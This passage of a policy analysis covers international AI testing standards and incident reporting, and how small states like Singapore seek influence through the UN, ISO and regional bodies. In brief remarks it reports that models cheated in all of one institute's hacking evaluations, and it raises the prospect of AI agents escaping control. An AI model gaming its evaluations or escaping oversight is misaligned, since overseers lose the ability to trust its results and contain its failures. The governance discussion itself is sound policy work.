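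The Seoul model has come closest to being put into practice, through the international network of institutes, although the network includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy. The network took about 20 months from its first meeting to complete its guidance for evaluators, not much less than the 27 months SC 42 planned for the incident form. The guidance is not a formal standard, and it covers how to test models, not how dangerous a model may be.

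Fort expected the signatories to agree on thresholds more easily because they had similar values. This now looks less likely, because the American centre's duties include opposing burdensome foreign regulation and the White House briefly kept new models from British testers in 2026. To set a common safety threshold, the members would have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release, which is much closer to regulation than agreeing on a testing method.

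The US-China model has made little visible progress. In March 2026, NIST listed tracking strategic competition with China among the American centre's main areas of work (NIST, 2026), and China is not in the network. Fort's choice of incident response for this group still makes sense, because each country would benefit if the other could contain an escaped agent. But describing a failure in detail can reveal a weakness in a leading company's models, which rivals have good reason not to share.

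The inclusive model has been more useful than Fort's ratings suggest. Singapore's testing document and the OECD's incident form both went to SC 42, where American and Chinese experts already meet. Fort was right that SC 42 is slow, but its lack of expertise matters less when specialists write a detailed text before the committee starts, as they did in both cases. She had suggested that a smaller group could write standards and then submit them to SC 42, and this combination now looks more promising than any of the three models alone.

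### Whether formal standards can keep up

If ISO/IEC 25870 is published on time, it will appear about six weeks before the EU's main high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois will be in force by then. Regulators will have designed their forms and companies will have built software to fill them in, a situation the original proposal was meant to avoid.

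In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up some AI standards by skipping the final vote if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments made during the enquiry would wait for the next version. A known mistake could therefore remain in a standard that companies were already using to comply with the law.

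Speed also matters less for standards on incident reports than for standards on capability tests. A test of hacking skill can become too easy within a year, while a report will still need the model's version and the date of the failure. Governments could also use the draft reporting form before it is final, perhaps in the international reporting pilot that Singapore proposed in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Officials would learn which questions companies could not answer and could still change them.

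Industry influence is harder to address. Standards work takes years of meetings, and employers usually pay for their experts' time, which favours large companies. Fort warns that SC 42's members are mostly general standards organisations that rely on people in their own countries for knowledge of AI, so companies could dominate the advice they receive. In Europe, a complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of JTC 21's work and the range of its experts. JTC 21 has set up a group to make participation more inclusive.

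Companies have to be involved, because they know how their systems fail and what their logs contain. But they also have an interest in a form that requires little information about their mistakes. Institute staff have no product to protect, so they could challenge the companies, although they would have to be careful with anything a developer had told them in confidence. Non-profit organisations can join as liaisons, who can comment but not vote, if two-thirds of the participating members voting agree. Most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall, so a small charity may have to pay to read the rules it wants to criticise. Zero drafts are free, and anyone can comment on them.

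The science of testing AI may also be too immature for strict standards. AISI reports that models cheated in all its hacking evaluations, which gives a committee good reason not to make a score on such a test a condition of release. A premature standard could be worse than none, since companies might train their models to pass it and buyers might trust the result. NIST's planned zero draft on testing avoids this by offering a general framework without choosing particular methods, but two laboratories could both follow the framework and still get scores that are not comparable. Standards for keeping records and describing incidents are a better place to start because they do not depend on knowing which test is right.

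Political rivalry affects technical texts too. Other countries may distrust even a good draft from NIST because the American centre has a duty to promote American dominance of standards. ISO's voting rules offer some protection, because no country can push a text through or block it alone, but they cannot make a country use a standard it voted against. The incident form has better prospects than a safety threshold, since a government can adopt the form without changing which models its companies may sell.

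## How smaller states seek a voice

Suppose the hospital with the faulty drug chatbot is the only one in an island state of 100,000 people. Foreign companies made both the chatbot and the model behind it. The health ministry can stop using the chatbot, but it can't make either company hand over logs, and neither company would worry much about losing such a small customer. Nobody at the ministry can test the model. ISO's AI committee is writing a form for reporting incidents like this one. But the island's only digital policy official also handles telephone licences and data protection, and can't spend two or three years attending its meetings.

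Here, a smaller state is one with no leading AI developer and little market power. A middle power has more of either, such as Germany with its large market or Britain with its large institute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep some control over the technology they use. Even a middle power may have to wait for news, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. Smaller states also differ greatly among themselves. Finland, Norway and Singapore are rich and have well-staffed governments, so their successes are weak evidence of what Malawi or Vanuatu could achieve.

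At a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in *Thematic discussion 3*, a Costa Rican co-chair said that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. She added that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15 per cent. She argued that this imbalance also concentrates the evidence, because those with the most computing power have more say over which risks testers measure and in which languages. Latvia's delegate said that leading models are falling further behind in small languages such as Latvian, which has two million speakers. A tester who works in English could easily miss a fault that appears only in Latvian.

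### The Finland and Norway call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks three groups to act:

- companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
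- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, introduce "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

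The passage on incidents is only a few words long and doesn't define a serious safety incident, set a deadline or specify who would share reports with whom. The call also asks companies for "mandatory" testing, although only governments can make testing mandatory.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the start, along with the president of the European Commission. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries four days later and noted that the United States and China had not joined. Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) put the number above 30 by mid-October, most of them European. The early signatories included Germany, Canada and Australia, so the demand did not come from smaller states alone. The larger states' support probably helped, since companies have more reason to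 listen to Germany than to Iceland.

The call led to more meetings and another text. On 28 October, Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of leaders, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the international reporting pilot. He argued that lessons from a serious incident should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It cites the Finland and Norway call as part of the groundwork for its commitments. Its passage on incidents is more detailed than the call's. It covers serious cyber and AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm, and envisages sharing among governments, among companies and between the two. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening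 the existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

They made a firmer commitment on test results, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This may be the declaration's most useful promise for a small country. If they keep it, the island's health ministry could look up a model for free before buying a chatbot built on it, without needing its own evaluator.

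*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. This is hard to dispute on incident reporting, because the text sets no deadline or penalty. Google, Meta and xAI also did not sign. The signatories' size is not the only reason for the weakness, since the US government, the most powerful in the field, also settled for a promise. AI executives who met at the White House in September signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

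### Singapore's technical work

Singapore has tried to become useful enough that larger countries and companies want to work with it. Its institute ran the main multilingual tests in one of the international network's joint exercises, and its testing guide became a proposal at ISO.

This reputation may now be helping Singapore gain access to the models themselves. In June 2026 Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

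However, the memorandum does not give Singapore a right of access to models. "Technical exchanges" could mean that Singapore's staff test an unreleased model, or that the two sides discuss results Anthropic already has. Anthropic announced the agreement as it opened an office in Singapore. This suggests that, along with its skill in testing, Singapore benefited from its value as a business centre, which most smaller states can't offer.

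The day before the Anthropic agreement, Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said that the country and several others had approached frontier companies about transparency and early warning of threats (AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026)). Asking as a group makes sense because a company can ignore one small government more easily than several. If they succeed, they could hear about an escaped agent sooner than Australia did.

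Singapore shares some of its experience with countries that have fewer staff. The Digital Forum of Small States, conceived in 2022, brings together the officials who lead digital policy in such countries. Its members wanted a collection of practical advice on AI, allAfrica reports. In response, Singapore and Rwanda produced IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States*, which describes how members have put their AI policies into practice, and launched it at the UN in September 2024. A playbook can save officials months of work, but it does not give their countries a say over standards or models.

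Singapore's ministers have used speeches to seek a voice for small states. In September, Tan Kiat How said that countries with different approaches to regulation could still agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wants governments, technology companies and the wider international community to agree a compact on AI. He argues that small states must help to shape it (CNA, 2026, *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact*).

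Technical work may do more for Singapore than these speeches, because a committee that needs a draft can use a good one from any country. But such work is expensive, and a poorer state would probably have to choose something much narrower, such as tests in a language that nobody else covers.

### Pooling through regional bodies

The European Union is the strongest example of states pooling their influence. Estonia or Malta would have little leverage over OpenAI on its own, but as EU members they share an AI Office that can investigate and fine model developers. In return, they accept common rules, including the postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems, and incident reports on the most capable models go mainly to the AI Office rather than to their own officials.

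Latvia's delegate told the UN meeting that people gathering data for an open European language model had to remove millions of articles planted by a disinformation network. They had no channel for warning other developers, who might have trained their models on the same articles. Latvia wants incident reporting to cover corrupted training data. It is an EU member, but the EU's definition of a serious incident would not normally include such a case, since the harm hasn't happened yet.

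Regional bodies elsewhere have much less power. ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian countries, has a voluntary framework for AI but no regulator comparable to the AI Office. Its members are working with Japan to compare that framework with the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan developed with other G7 countries. The Japanese adviser Yoichi Iida said they had found far more similarities than gaps, and attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. The similarities could save companies some work, and officials could use the comparison to see which questions in a reporting form would suit both groups.

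Such comparisons can also make rules look more alike than they are. A representative of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the same meeting that both ISO and the EU's AI Act use the word "transparency". He said ISO uses it to mean that a model's decisions are explainable, while the Act requires logs and other evidence. Someone who compared only the headings would miss that a company could meet ISO's requirement and still have no logs to show an investigator.

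The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it cannot fine developers and does not appear to run a reporting system for AI incidents. The large combined population of its 55 members could eventually give them some bargaining power, but Africa received only 3 per cent of the world's investment in data centres in 2024, according to the Costa Rican co-chair.

Smaller groups of countries can pool staff without adopting common laws. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). So far this is only an announcement. If each of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries paid for five evaluators, they would have a team of 40, which is large enough to test models seriously and which Iceland could never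 justify by itself.

A smaller state can also draw on the expertise of a middle power. In November 2026 Britain and Norway signed a statement that AISI and AI Norway, its Norwegian counterpart, would share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. The arrangement also depends on Britain's own access to models. If the White House again asked developers to keep new models from AISI, Norway would lose some of this information too.

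### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations now has two AI initiatives meant to serve all its members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI.

The panel's 40 experts wrote their preliminary report in three months and presented it at the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 July, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). One of the experts told the meeting that fragmented rules hurt developing countries most, because these countries rely on systems they can't inspect, audit or adapt to their own needs. She added that people rarely test whether governance frameworks work, and that any testing is usually done by the company that built the system.

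A report like this gives the island's official a free summary of the science from people who don't work for her suppliers. But the panel can only assess existing evidence, so if developers don't publish reports of their incidents, its 40 experts will struggle to determine how often agents escape.

Delegations from 163 countries came to the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, so at least 30 of the UN's 193 members were missing. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the two co-chairs, acknowledged criticism that the meeting could not accommodate every member state, the Global Network Initiative reports. Estimates of the number of participants range from 2,200 to more than 4,200.

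Several smaller states raised incident reporting. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that when a safety failure occurs in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn from it before the same failure happens in their own countries. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on a few practical measures before the next dialogue, including shared terms and incident reports that different systems can read. Each country would keep its own laws and introduce the changes as its institutions became able to handle them. ISO is trying to do something similar with its reporting form, so the two efforts could support each other.

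Little of this reached the official conclusions. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and risks, the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not mention incident reporting.

Many poorer countries may come to the UN mainly to get access to AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares governments' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Of the recurring themes, universal access to the technology seemed most likely to produce commitments. A government with few computers and unreliable electricity has good reason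 to care about access first. But if it buys systems that nobody in the country can inspect, it will also need to hear about their failures.

Smaller states have gained some influence over how the dialogue works. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it in 2026. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, will co-chair it with South Korea when it meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs write the summary, so they could give incident reporting more prominence next time, but they can't make companies report anything.

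### Hosting summits

A government that hosts a summit can influence the agenda and the choice of speakers. At India's AI summit in February 2026, participants in a safety session discussed what middle powers and poorer countries could do together. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records proposals for transparent incident reporting and for an international incident-response centre, which nobody appears to have set up since.

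India is far larger than these states, few of which could afford a summit on that scale. Norway and Finland avoided most of the cost by meeting online. In April 2026, Singapore hosted a less glamorous event, a meeting of ISO's AI committee. That meeting had the advantage of being part of a continuing process. The committee's experts still have to finish a document based on Singapore's draft, whereas the leaders who attend a summit may never return to the subject.

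### Who takes part

The lists of members and signatories show which countries these efforts have reached.

| Group | Size | African countries | Small island countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Kenya | Singapore |
| Finland and Norway call, first signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Kenya and South Africa | Bahrain, Iceland, Ireland and Singapore |
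| Paris Declaration | 9 countries | Sierra Leone | Bahrain |

No country from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands appears in the table. Some may have signed the Finland and Norway call later, since it remained open. Most of the island countries in the table are wealthy.

Formal standards bodies include more countries, at least on paper. ISO's AI committee had 65 national members in August 2024, counting observers, but that total does not show how many were African or island states. Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. The organisers of the committee's Singapore meeting expected an average of about seven experts per national body. A country that sends one person, or none, has the same vote as one that sends 20, but it will have much less influence on the wording beforehand.

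According to the UN panel's preliminary assessment, as the Costa Rican co-chair reported it, 118 countries, about 61 per cent of the UN's members, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions on AI governance. Most are poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. These countries can speak at the dialogue, but the negotiations over testing methods and reporting forms mostly take place elsewhere.

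### Whether to create a new institution

The most ambitious proposal in the Finland and Norway call is a new international institution. Singapore cautiously supports the idea. Balakrishnan told the UN in September that countries need common rules and testing standards and "potentially" a new body, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

Smaller states have good reason to want a permanent international body, because its staff could do work that their own ministries can't. A hospital on an island of 100,000 people could send its AI incident report to that body, which would compare it with reports from other countries and ask the developer for an explanation. The developer might ignore the island's ministry, but it would find an international body harder to ignore. If membership were universal, the island would also have a vote.

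Konstantinos Komaitis agrees with the call's demands for testing and incident reporting but doubts that the world needs a central overseer. He thinks the more urgent problem is that too few institutions can test and challenge frontier AI independently, so governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. He proposes building expertise in many countries and connecting it.

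Komaitis takes internet security as his model. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was disorganised. The CERT Coordination Center followed, but countries, companies and industries formed their own response teams rather than making it a world authority. Since 1990 these teams have exchanged information through a forum called FIRST. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in the same way, with common standards for tests and reports, an accreditation system, and controlled access to models. Not every country would need a laboratory for frontier models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

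The comparison has a weakness that Komaitis partly concedes when he notes how concentrated AI is. A security team can inspect its own network at any time, but a team in Nairobi testing a closed model through the developer's public service can't see the logs, the training data or an unreleased version unless the developer agrees. Spreading expertise doesn't give small institutes this access, and they are in a poor position to demand it. His plan would also require some kind of central organisation to run the accreditation and maintain the standards. He and the supporters of a new institution differ mainly over how much power that organisation should have.

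A more basic objection is that neither plan can achieve much without the United States and China. The two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, and an institution could hardly verify what happens inside their data centres without their consent. Their cooperation looks unlikely soon, given the split described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A company's signature is only a partial substitute for its government's. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, but the White House had already shown in September that it could interrupt their cooperation with a foreign government.

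The objection is strongest against verification and thresholds. Sharing incident reports requires less agreement, because the people harmed can report too. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a lesson for middle powers from earlier cyber crises, which countries handled better together than apart. The lesson seems to apply at least as well to smaller states. If the 30 or so countries behind the call used the same reporting form, they could discover, for example, that chatbots built on one model had given hospitals in six of them the same wrong dose. They could then warn the others without permission from Washington or Beijing. They would still need the model's developer to find out why it gave that dose.
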